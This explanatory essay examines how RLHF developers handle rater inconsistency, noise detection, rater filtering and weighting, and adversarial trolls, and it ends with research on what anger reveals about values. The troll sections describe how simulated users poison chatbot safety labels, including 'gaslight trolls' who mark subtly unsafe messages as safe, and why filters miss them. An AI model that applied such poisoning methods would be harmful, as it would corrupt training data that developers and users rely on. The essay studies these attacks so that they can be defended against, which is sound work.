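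Ghafouri and colleagues used their own judgment to make these classifications, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They decided nobody could have one about small talk, so they classified all 18 small-talk cases as non-attitudes. But a careless rater, or one who used the scale differently each time, could have produced the same scores. They had also selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent. The table therefore doesn't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes, and they say their method cannot estimate that share.

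Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared people's harm ratings for requests that differed in wording. They judged three pairs to be equivalent. In those pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for a dangerous way to run a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Raters as a group also scored the first version 15 points higher on average, so they may have seen a difference that the researchers did not. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one request clearly more harmful, but people rated the milder request more than 15 points higher about 8% of the time.

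### Do unsteady raters change the result?

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the less consistent raters would therefore make the labels stricter. If inconsistency were only random noise around a shared average, removing them would leave the average about the same.

To see how this affects small panels, they simulated drawing five raters for each of the 150 requests and called a request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of requests. But in their detailed results, panels of steadier raters changed 17 labels (11%) compared with panels drawn from everyone, and panels of less steady raters changed another 11 (7%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, so the filter alone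 changes closer to 11%. Removing a random half of the raters would probably also flip some close calls, but they don't report that comparison.

A more serious problem is how Ghafouri and colleagues measured steadiness. Without exact repeats, they grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request about self-harm and 20 to every request about privacy. These scores never vary within a theme, so the rater counts as perfectly consistent. Another rater gives 90 to dangerous requests and 20 to mild ones, whatever the theme. These scores vary as much within themes as across them, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

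Li and colleagues generated the requests to range from benign to harmful, so the second rater may just be drawing finer distinctions. The 13-point gap may partly arise because some people judge by topic and others by severity. That difference could come from their values or from how carefully they read.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' consistency varied gradually, with no separate group of bad raters. Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits predicted almost none of this variation. Their evidence shows that developers should check for inconsistency, but they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would improve a reward model.

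### What a noise detector flags

Developers without repeat labels sometimes use software to estimate how many of their labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a tool called Cleanlab on five preference datasets. It flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, so they estimated that 39% of the dataset was noise. Their estimate was 48% for SHP, another dataset of human judgments, but less than 4% for HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2.

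Cleanlab flags a label when a model trained on other parts of the same data confidently predicts a different one. It has no access to the raters or the right answers, so a flag means that the label is surprising given how people labelled similar texts.

Part of the 39% may come from how Pan and colleagues set up the problem. They train models to score answers one at a time, but HH-RLHF records which of two answers a rater preferred. Its training portion has 160,800 comparisons, exactly half of 321,600, which suggests that they split each comparison into one answer labeled good and one labeled bad.

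Splitting comparisons into separate labels for each answer can create contradictions even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a rater prefers a good answer to a middling one, and later prefers a middling answer to a poor one. Middling answers then have both good and bad labels. A tool that checks each answer without the one it was compared with may flag some of these labels as errors. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer separately, which may help explain its much lower estimate.

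Pan and colleagues' training method assumes that each answer has one true score and that similar texts have similar true scores. It treats labels that depart from the consensus on similar texts as noise. This is a reasonable way to find typing errors in a task with right answers. But if three in ten people sincerely prefer blunt replies, their labels will repeatedly depart from the consensus, and the method cannot distinguish those labels from mistakes. Similar texts can also deserve very different scores, as when two recipes are identical except that one contains a dangerous amount of an ingredient.

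Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how much data their training method should ignore. When they tested that method on three datasets, they knew which labels were wrong because they had flipped some themselves, but they don't know which of the flagged labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. The 39% is an estimate of how many labels the tool flagged as surprising, and an unknown share of those are errors.

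### When many raters shift together

Even attentive people with clear preferences may judge differently when they are tired or upset. If one rater is harsh after a bad night and another is lenient after a good one, their errors tend to cancel out over many labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what happens if stressful work pushes many raters in the same direction. They suspect that raters under strain start to favour answers that immediately comfort and validate the user.

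They use invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose strained raters provide 20% of the labels, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer from 50% to 65%. That answer's overall share of labels rises to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to its score gap. At the strength setting of 5 from our earlier example, training would make the system give the comforting answer about 65% of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not help. Checking whether raters agree might not reveal the problem, because the strained raters would have shifted together.

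Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a way to test it, but present no data from raters. Most evidence of psychological strain among data workers comes from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material, rather than from comparing AI answers. One of their five predictions is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows as they see more distressing content. Testing this would require records that AI companies keep private.

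The pilot study they plan would instead measure how publicly available models respond to 200 prompts, including messages about grief and loneliness. It could show that training made a model more comforting, but not that the raters' state was the reason. Their predictions are also about distress, so even a positive result would not show that angry raters judge badly.

### Telling the causes apart

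Some of these checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But repeats alone can't show whether a rater was careless or had no opinion, and they can't identify raters who consistently misread a criterion such as "helpful". A developer therefore needs several tests, and should look for a lasting difference in values only after checking the other explanations.

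| Cause | Test that can detect it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Include items with an obvious answer, such as two identical responses or a reply that only repeats the prompt | Discard the careless labels and review the rater's other work |
| No opinion (non-attitude) | Repeat the question on another day and offer an "unsure" option | Discard the labels or give them less weight |
| Opinion formed on the spot (constructed preference) | Reword the question | Ask about specific qualities separately, and treat the label as weak evidence |
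| Unclear request or criterion | Ask raters how they understood it, and compare interpretations across groups | Clarify the wording and collect new labels |
| Passing state | Repeat items at different times and after different kinds of work | Improve working conditions and collect the affected labels again |
| Lasting difference in taste or values | Check whether the same people still disagree when the task is clear and each of them answers consistently | Keep the labels, along with a record of which rater gave each one |

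## Whom do quality filters remove?

Few projects run all of these tests on every rater. Developers more often use quicker filters, most of which measure how well a rater agrees with others, such as the researchers or other raters. These filters remove people who click without reading, but they can also remove people who read carefully and disagree.

### The case for filtering

Keeping every label can also mislead a developer who cares about minority views. Suppose nobody prefers answer A to answer B, but a fifth of the raters click at random. A will still get about 10% of the labels, and the developer could mistake those random clicks for a minority view.

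Filtering helps when questions have right answers. *CompOrca* (2026) covers a nearly factual task, deciding whether an answer fulfils the request. Two people who labelled the same 150 examples agreed on 96.7% of them. A single pass of automated labelling matched the human labels on 83.3% of 450 examples, many of them difficult. Keeping only the 300 examples on which five passes agreed raised the match rate to 92.0%.

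Combining several people's labels can help in the same way. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), individual raters comparing summaries agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label among three raters agreed 77% of the time.

Better data can also greatly improve a reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of difficult comparisons on which guessing scores about 50%. Models trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60%, while a model of the same size trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The two datasets differ in many ways, so filtering may explain only part of the gap.

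Removing raters has worked less well than combining their labels. The summarization team found that leaving out the raters who agreed least "did not help". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that excluding low-confidence labels generally didn't help reward models either. Every filter discards some data, and the labels it removes may be only slightly worse than the ones it keeps.

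### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria to choose InstructGPT's raters. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers did both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also scored each candidate's replies to delicate prompts out of seven, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both marking and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the replies.

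A 75% cutoff can pass a careless candidate and fail a careful one. Suppose one candidate clicks at random on 40% of the texts and agrees with the researchers on the rest. Half of the random clicks will match by luck, so this candidate scores about 80% and passes. Another candidate reads every text but disagrees with the researchers on 30% of them because of a different view of when political content is offensive. That candidate scores 70% and fails.

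Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same agencies without the screening test. Its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team, and liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as the screened team did. The screening may still have removed people with unusual views, because a few such people would hardly change these averages.

Whether a developer should remove people who disagree depends on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

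- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. The designers can overrule or remove anyone who departs from it.
- **Evidence:** raters help the designers find something out. If it is a fact, the designers should choose people who are likely to know it. If it is public opinion, they need a representative group, and removing people for disagreeing distorts the result.
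- **Authority:** raters have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Selecting them for agreement with the designers takes away the independence on which that right depends.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On that reading, their agreement tests were appropriate. A company that used the same tests but advertised its model as reflecting what the public wants would be shifting responsibility for its own choices onto its raters.

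Anthropic's researchers chose raters differently in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so they spot-checked the writing and didn't filter by agreement. They banned only a few people, for very low-quality data. The researchers later found that they agreed with raters about 63% of the time, which they called poor. But they had let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so some of the disagreement may have come from different interpretations. Selecting raters by their writing also favours fluent people over people who have good judgment but write plainly.

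Researchers can also enforce agreement after hiring. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments, researchers checked a sample of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if at least 90% of the sample matched their own labels. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to about 90%. Early disputes included how an assistant should discuss gun control and marijuana legalization. The team blamed overly simple criteria, and agreement rose by about 15% after the criteria were changed. The raters may have come to understand the task better, or learned to predict the researchers' answers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used the same threshold and warned that aiming for complete agreement could introduce the research team's own biases.

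Outsiders know little about how the largest developers now choose raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found details about InstructGPT's contractors but no further information from OpenAI about GPT-4 or later work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes checking raters against an expert as the industry's usual method. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists this as standard, along with checking raters against one another, and describes one project that built up a group of "super-raters" who agreed closely with experts.

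Academic projects often screen raters by reputation. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, admitted only raters with high approval rates, which generally means earlier clients had accepted most of their work. If those clients rejected work for being unusual, the filter would have excluded dissenters before the project began.

### Majority votes and deleted outliers

A majority vote removes labels rather than people. If 70% of people choose A, a majority of five randomly drawn raters will choose A 84% of the time, and a majority of eleven will do so 92% of the time. The larger panel makes fewer mistakes if A is correct, but it erases the view of the other 30% more often if they hold a different value.

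Wang and colleagues went further and deleted outliers before averaging. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, the team kept the three most similar scores and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three scores were more than two points apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero.

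| Raters' scores | Three most similar | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Dropped, because the average rounds to zero |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Dropped, because the scores are four points apart |
| −3, −3, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | Kept, and recorded as "the second is much better" |

The first two examples come from Wang and colleagues, and the third applies their rules to a more divided group. In the third, two of the five raters think the first answer is much better, but the final record shows strong agreement on the second answer. The rules can therefore hide a serious division, yet they remove the pair in the first row, where the raters disagree only mildly.

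Wang and colleagues report that filtering raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting labels that disagree raises this number whether or not they were mistakes. A reward model trained on the filtered data provides better evidence for filtering, since it ranked first among more than 140 on a public benchmark in October 2024. But that benchmark also marks one answer in each pair as better, so it couldn't show whether the model had lost information about disagreement.

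High agreement can even make labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and focused on getting raters to agree. Their categories grouped *America's Funniest Home Videos* with the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would have done so.

Outlier filters can also remove people who just score harshly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, give the example of two people using a hundred-point scale, one scoring everything between 0 and 10 and the other between 90 and 100. They might rank every answer in the same order, yet the first would look like an outlier in a group of generous scorers. Comparing rankings as well as scores would show that the two agree on the order.

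### Weighting people by their record

Developers can also keep everyone and give some people's votes more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers, using medical records as an example. The method can start from the majority's answers and work out how often each person matches them. It then gives more weight to people who match more often, revises the answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

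If the two possible labels are equally likely at the start and raters make independent mistakes, the right weight for a rater who is correct with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

| How often the rater is right | Weight | Effect of this rater's vote for A |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +2.2 | Multiplies the odds of A by 9 |
| 60% | +0.4 | Multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 |
| 50% (a coin-flipper) | 0 | None |
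| 10% | −2.2 | Divides the odds of A by 9 |

The answer with the higher total weight wins. One rater who is right 90% of the time can outvote three who are right 60% of the time, because the first has a weight of 2.2 and the other three have 0.4 each. A rater who is right 10% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, as long as the developer reverses their votes. Someone who has misread the instructions and always marks the worse answer as better gives perfect information once their votes are reversed.

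On a question of value, the same arithmetic can reverse a dissenting rater's vote. Suppose most raters like flattering answers, and one dislikes them so much that she matches the consensus only 10% of the time. When she votes for a blunt answer, the method counts her vote as strong evidence that the flattering one is better, which misrepresents her more than deleting her vote would.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built this idea into the Bradley–Terry model. Their version, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a number η (eta), the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference:

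P(rater prefers A to B) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

When η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When it is 0.5, the rater's choices have no effect on the scores, and when it is close to 0, the model reverses them. Chen and colleagues describe raters with an η near 0 as "malicious or poorly informed". That description is reasonable for a method designed to recover a single correct ranking, but in preference data such a rater may instead want something else.

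Raters usually count as reliable if they agree with the consensus. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with each rater's reliability, η, at 1, because most raters are good. If there are too many bad raters for that, Chen and colleagues suggest testing people on pairs with known answers. The answers can come from experts, or the developer can use pairs on which more than ten people voted and at least 90% agreed.

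Dissenters usually disagree with the consensus only on some topics. One might match it on 90% of questions about code but 20% of questions about when a system should refuse a request. If each topic makes up half of her work, she matches the consensus 55% of the time overall and gets a weight of 0.2, so the developer almost ignores a good judge of code. Estimating her reliability separately for each topic would raise her weight on code to 2.2 but lower her weight on refusals to −1.4, so her votes on refusals would count for the side she rejects. More precise estimates of reliability can therefore do more harm on questions that have no right answer.

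Some filters avoid this problem because they don't judge raters by whether they agree with the consensus. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, looked for raters who favoured the left or right side of the screen. If software places the answers at random, a rater's opinions about them can't produce this habit. In one set of comparisons of people's ages, a rater clicked left 63 times and never right.

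Xu and colleagues also tried to limit false accusations to about 10% of the people they flagged, and came close in simulations. One of the 17 people they flagged in the age comparisons had clicked left 32 times and right 48 times, which could easily be chance. A developer should look at borderline cases like this one before dismissing anybody.

### When people give false feedback on purpose

A public chatbot also gets feedback from trolls, who try to teach it bad behaviour. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to filter them out. The researchers took messages that people had already labelled safe or unsafe and assigned them to simulated users, half honest and half trolls, who each labelled about ten. They trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and measured how often it misjudged new ones.

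Like Cleanlab, the filters treated a label as suspicious if a model trained on other labels predicted a different one. The table shows the classifier's error rates for two kinds of troll. With only honest users and no filter, its error rate was 4%.

| Filter | Trolls who reverse 80% of their labels | Trolls who mark subtly unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
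| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, and suspicious messages from everyone else | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the right labels | 8% | 5% |

Judging users by their whole record helped against the first kind of troll, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. But removing users entirely did worse than removing individual messages, since it also discarded their correct labels. Combining the two methods worked best, though 46% of the messages the combined filter removed were false positives.

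All three filters made results worse against the second kind of troll, which Ju and colleagues call the "gaslight troll". These trolls contribute only subtly unsafe messages and mark them all as safe, so the data contain no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A filter that learns what is normal from the data can't easily recognise the false labels. Even when there were no trolls, the filters removed some good labels from honest users and raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6%.

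Ju and colleagues then tried to find trolls in real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had released to the public. Looking at a user's other messages helped here too. But the users in this data hadn't labelled anything, so the researchers asked crowdworkers whether each message was a good response. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. By this standard, someone who swears at a chatbot for ignoring a question three times looks like a troll even if the complaint is accurate, while a calm user who gives false feedback may not.

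In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) kept the trolls' labels and reversed them. Five of 50 simulated users labelled each message, and a statistical method called latent class analysis sorted the messages into two groups using only the pattern of labels. In the hardest case, 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. A majority vote would then be right about 2% of the time, but latent class analysis recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. It did badly when the trolls answered at random, because random labels contain no pattern to reverse.

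The pattern of labels shows which messages belong together, but not which group is safe. Ilagan assumed the larger group was safe, because a decent chatbot should produce mostly safe messages. No similar assumption would help with a dispute over whether answers should be blunt or gentle. The method could find two camps, but the developer would have to decide whether to call either one trolls.

Both studies predate most of today's chatbots. They used simulated trolls and simple safe-or-unsafe labels, and Ilagan didn't test the two methods against each other. Their results are good evidence about how sabotage, whether consistent or random, affects a filter, but weaker evidence about how people try to mislead a current system.

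### Telling a troll from a sincere minority

A troll and a sincere dissenter can have the same record of steady disagreement, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

| Evidence | Random clicker | Troll who reverses every answer | Sincere dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question twice | Changes answer about half the time | Gives the same answer | Usually gives the same answer |
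| Questions of fact | About half right | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Reasons for a choice | Often missing or irrelevant | May not fit other choices | Help to predict other choices |
| One answer better in every respect | Picks either | Picks the worse one | Picks the better one |

Repeating questions is the best way to find the random clicker. Liu and colleagues compared it with checking raters against an expert, which works poorly when reasonable people disagree. If a careful rater and an expert each lean 70/30 towards the same answer, like the ten unsure raters in the earlier example, they will agree only 58% of the time, while a random clicker will agree with the expert 50% of the time. On repeated questions, a careful rater who guesses on a tenth of the pairs will give the same answer 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the random clicker.

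Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones. Asking raters to judge the same pair twice requires fewer labels, but the software should also swap the two answers' positions, or someone who always clicks left will look perfectly consistent. Repeated questions also won't identify a troll who reverses every answer, because those answers are as consistent as sincere ones.

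Factual questions can distinguish trolls from people with different preferences. A person who prefers blunt answers still knows that Paris is the capital of France, while a troll who reverses every answer will get it wrong. *Cicero* (2018), a system for collecting labels and arguments from crowdworkers, required people to pass a training quiz before they could start. But the answers to such questions must not depend on values. Including a question about whether a joke about politicians is offensive would make the quiz another test of agreement with the researchers. A troll can also answer an obvious quiz honestly and start lying afterwards, so a developer should mix factual questions into the ordinary work.

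Written reasons can reveal what someone cares about. If a rater says she prefers answers that refer people to a doctor, the developer can check whether she still prefers them on new medical questions. But the quality of the writing is a poor substitute for this check. *Cicero* discusses selecting people whose explanations are more complex than average, yet in one of its tasks, complexity had no significant correlation with accuracy after people had gone through the training. Trolls can also get a language model to write convincing reasons.

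Another test uses pairs of answers where different values favor the same choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. A rater who puts accuracy first and one who cares most about calming the user may choose different answers, but they should agree if one answer is both more accurate and more calming. The paper measures how often raters go against all the relevant principles at once, and finds that they did so frequently in two safety datasets. A sincere dissenter should rarely do this, unlike a troll. But the developer writes the list of principles, so a rater who cares about a value missing from it may seem to choose arbitrarily.

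Even these tests can't identify a troll who answers factual questions correctly, gives coherent reasons and lies only about one disputed value. Someone who sincerely holds the view the troll professes would give the same answers. Neither person's labels show any sign of poor quality, so a developer who wants to exclude them both has to object to the view itself.

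## What does anger reveal about what a person values?

A sincere dissenter's label shows which answer they prefer, but not what is at stake for them. An angry complaint seems to show more, because people seldom get angry about things that don't matter to them, and they usually say what they are angry about. Research on anger supports treating it as evidence that someone feels wronged, but it also gives reasons to doubt that the angriest person has the most at stake.

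### Anger as a demand for consideration

Psychologists at the Center for Evolutionary Psychology in Santa Barbara developed the recalibrational theory of anger. They propose that people get angry when they infer that someone gives their welfare too little weight, and that anger evolved because it pushes the offender to give it more.

*Anger*, from the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, gives the example of a friend who ruins your silk scarf. You would probably feel little or no anger if she used it as a tourniquet to stop her child bleeding to death, but you would probably be angry if she used it to wipe ketchup off her face because the napkins were too far away. You lose the scarf either way, but only the second use suggests that she hardly cares about you.

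The theory's central quantity is the welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures the weight one person gives another's welfare relative to their own. Suppose a colleague can gain 5 units of welfare by doing something that reduces yours by 10. If she weighed your welfare at 60% of her own, your loss would count as 6 to her, more than her gain, so she would hold back. At 40%, it would count as only 4, and she would go ahead. If she does go ahead, her ratio towards you is at most 5/10, or one half, and could be much lower.

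The act shows how she regards you only if she knew what she would gain, what would be lost and who would lose it. If she had no idea that the loss would fall on you, you learn little from the act.

Whether you get angry also depends on how much weight you expected the other person to give your welfare. If you expect a close friend to weigh your welfare at 80% of her own, an act that implies 50% is an insult. If you expect 30% from a stranger, the same act may not bother you. The theory also offers a reason why a sincere apology often ends anger even without compensation. In the theory, the purpose of anger is to get the offender to give the angry person's welfare more weight, and the apology suggests that the offender will do so in future.

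### Testing the theory

In *The grammar of anger* (2017), Sell, Sznycer and colleagues ran 23 experiments in six cultures: the United States, Australia, Romania, India, Turkey and the Shuar, who hunt and farm in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In one experiment, participants imagined that a classmate pushed in front of them at a payphone and made them miss their bus. They rated their anger and then learned that the classmate had been trying to save a winning lottery ticket. For Americans, the ticket was worth $1,000 in one version of the story and $5 in the other.

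The $5 version left people angrier in all five countries where the team used this story, by amounts ranging from 0.39 standard deviations in Romania to about 1.2 in the United States. This is evidence against equity theory, which explains anger as a reaction to unequal outcomes. On that theory, you should be angrier when the person who harms you gains more, because the gap between you is larger. If someone costs you 5, for example, the gap is 10 if they gain 5 and 7 if they gain 2.

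In another experiment, participants imagined finding a slug or a cockroach in their lunch, with a rude message, in front of their classmates. They were much angrier if the prankster had known whose lunch it was. Sell and colleagues contrast this with research finding that outsiders think criminals who pick their victims at random deserve more punishment. The wrongs that make victims angriest may therefore differ from those that neutral observers judge most harshly.

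The team also asked what people would say to someone they had angered. Participants preferred to argue that the harm was small, that they had needed the benefit badly, or that they hadn't known whom they were harming. Other participants imagined being the victim and said the same statements would calm them down. People therefore seem to understand quite well what an angry person is objecting to.

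One remark can affect two grievances at once. Sell and colleagues describe a husband whose wife has caught him cheating. If he says that the other woman was beautiful, he implies that he had a strong reason for hurting his wife, but also that he might leave her. If he says that the affair meant nothing, he reassures her that he will stay, but admits that he hurt her for something trivial. Someone who reads only her angry reply may be unable to tell which grievance it expresses.

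The results were less uniform among the Shuar. Shuar men imagined that a visitor had borrowed their chainsaw without asking, and their anger didn't differ significantly whether he wanted firewood or had to clear a tree that was blocking the truck home. Sell and colleagues suggest that they themselves had underestimated how much firewood matters to people who cook with it, but they did no follow-up interviews to check. Shuar women responded as the theory predicts to a similar story about a cooking pot, and so did a mixed group of Shuar in a later experiment. The team didn't have time to test the lunch story with the Shuar.

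In *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, Righi and Silva Júnior (2025) repeated the study with 225 people in Brazil and confirmed all six of its predictions. Participants first rated their anger, then learned one more fact and rated how their anger had changed on a scale from −3 (much less angry) to 3 (much angrier).

| What participants learned | Average change in anger |
|---|---|
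| The queue-jumper saved a ticket worth R$5,000 | −0.86 |
| The queue-jumper saved a ticket worth R$5 | −0.04 |
| The prankster knew whose lunch it was | +1.67 |
| The prankster didn't know whose lunch it was | −0.09 |

Two of the four facts made almost no difference. People may have already assumed that the queue-jumper had a trivial reason and that the prankster hadn't chosen them specifically. If so, their initial anger rested partly on guesses, and one new fact was enough to change it considerably.

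Both teams asked people to imagine being wronged instead of wronging them. The answers may reflect shared beliefs about when anger is reasonable as well as what people would feel. They are good evidence of what people think anger is about, but weaker evidence about the anger of someone who has just lost an afternoon's work.

A further criticism, from Wiegman's *Payback without Bookkeeping*, is that the urge to hit back may be older and simpler than the recalibrational theory implies. Wiegman points out that a male rat will attack an unfamiliar male who enters his territory, in ways that resemble revenge. But only a handful of species besides humans have shown any sensitivity to what others intend, and an animal that can't tell deliberate harm from accidental harm can't be tracking anyone's welfare tradeoff ratio. Wiegman suggests that people's attention to intentions comes from other abilities,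 such as learning about causes or social norms.

This argument is compatible with the experiments, which tested how anger works in people today, not how it began. Wiegman doesn't consider it decisive, but it suggests that some outbursts involve no judgment about how others regard us. Wiegman is inclined to count rage at a vending machine as one of these. Someone who kicks the machine wants their money or their crisps, and we would be wrong to infer that they feel disrespected.

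### Who can afford to be angry?

If anger is a form of bargaining, people who can do others more harm or more good have more bargaining power, so they should expect better treatment and get angry more easily when they don't get it. In *Formidability and the logic of human anger* (2009), Sell, Tooby and Cosmides tested this by comparing people's strength and attractiveness with how easily they got angry. Stronger men got angry more easily, felt entitled to better treatment and more often got their way in conflicts. More attractive women showed a similar pattern. Stronger men were also more in favour of using military force abroad, even though a man's own strength has no effect on the outcome of a modern war.

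An independent test gave the theory partial support. In *Anthropometric Correlates of Human Anger*, Price, Dunn and colleagues used a body scanner to measure 118 people, most of them students. Among 40 men aged 18 to 23, those with larger upper bodies were more prone to anger, with a correlation of 0.43, so size accounted for about 18% of the variation. The researchers had decided to leave out older participants after seeing few effects in the full sample, and choosing a subgroup this way makes chance findings more likely. When they included the 16 older men, most of the links between muscle and anger disappeared. Women who rated themselves as more attractive than others were more prone to anger, but most of the scanner's measures of attractiveness were unrelated to it.

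A correlation also can't show that strength makes men angrier, because angry men may spend more time at the gym, as Price and colleagues note. Sell responded in Pacific Standard's *Putin's Pecs* that the link remained after accounting for time spent on weight training. He also found it among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who have no gyms. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* describes a similar result among Aka hunter-gatherers, where stronger people had a reputation among their peers for being angrier. The link between strength and anger therefore has reasonable support, mainly among young men, but its explanation is less certain.

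Even a modest link matters when inferring values from anger. Suppose a manager's decision shows that he weighs each of two employees' welfare at no more than 50% of his own. One, a star salesperson who could easily leave, expects 90%. The other, who is on a temporary contract, expects 55%. He has treated them equally badly, but he is at least 40 points short of what the salesperson expects and may be only 5 points short of what the temporary worker expects. On the recalibrational theory, the salesperson will be much angrier. If the temporary worker expected only 40%, she might not be angry at all, and the manager could mistake her silence for contentment.

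Angry people may also look more formidable than they are. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) argue that the muscles that contract in an angry face are the ones that make a person look stronger, so the expression evolved to win conflicts as well as to signal them. But displays in a conflict can also show need. Sell and colleagues mention that bald eagles raise their crops when they fight over food, which reveals how empty their stomachs are, and that opponents are more likely to give up the food to a hungrier bird. A person's anger can likewise convey both how much they want something and how much trouble they could cause, and an observer who sees only its intensity can't separate the two.

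### How anger distorts judgment

Anger also affects what people believe about the event that provoked it. In experiments from 1993, the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Phoebe Ellsworth and Kari Edwards asked people to explain an ambiguous event. Angry participants held other people more responsible than sad participants did, and sad participants attributed more of it to circumstances. In work published in 2001, Jennifer Lerner and Keltner compared anger with fear. Fearful people were pessimistic about risks and chose cautiously, while angry people were optimistic and took more chances.

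Someone who is already angry may blame a person for what was bad luck. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) quotes the philosopher Glen Pettigrove, who drew a similar conclusion from several studies. A person who is angry about something at work is more likely to come home and kick the cat, and also more likely "to believe the cat deserves it".

These findings give more reason to doubt some parts of an angry complaint than others. Suppose a user writes that an assistant deleted her notes on purpose and that nobody could need the confirmation step that interrupts her every day. She is probably right that her notes are gone. But her anger is a reason to check her claim about who or what deleted them, and to be wary of her view that the confirmation step protects nobody.

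Observers also misjudge anger. In a 2023 study, William Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular messages, then asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the text. The readers saw more outrage than the writers had reported. A developer who asks people to mark which messages are angry may therefore overestimate how angry users are.

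A developer who looks for capitals and swearing can also make the opposite mistake and miss anger that is there. Srinivasan points out that some cultures teach children never to raise their voices or grimace when they are angry, and people who grew up that way can be angry without showing any of the usual signs.

### Can anger be right even when it does harm?

So far we have treated anger as a more or less reliable sign of what a person values. Philosophers also ask whether anger can be the correct response to a situation, the way a belief can be correct.

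Srinivasan begins with a 1965 Cambridge Union debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. The motion was that the American dream had been achieved at the expense of black Americans. Buckley agreed that they faced a "dastardly situation", but he argued that bitterness about the past would be self-destructive and warned that white Americans would respond violently to a radical confrontation. Srinivasan calls this kind of argument the counterproductivity critique, which holds that victims of injustice shouldn't get angry because their anger makes things worse.

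Srinivasan accepts, for the sake of argument, that anger often makes things worse. But she thinks this leaves open whether the anger is apt, meaning that it fits what happened. We ask this all the time. If you are angry that I was late, I might reply that I told you I would be, which disputes whether you have a reason to be angry. If an unfaithful lover replies that your anger will only lead to more cheating, that may be true, but it doesn't answer your complaint, and it gives you another reason to be angry.

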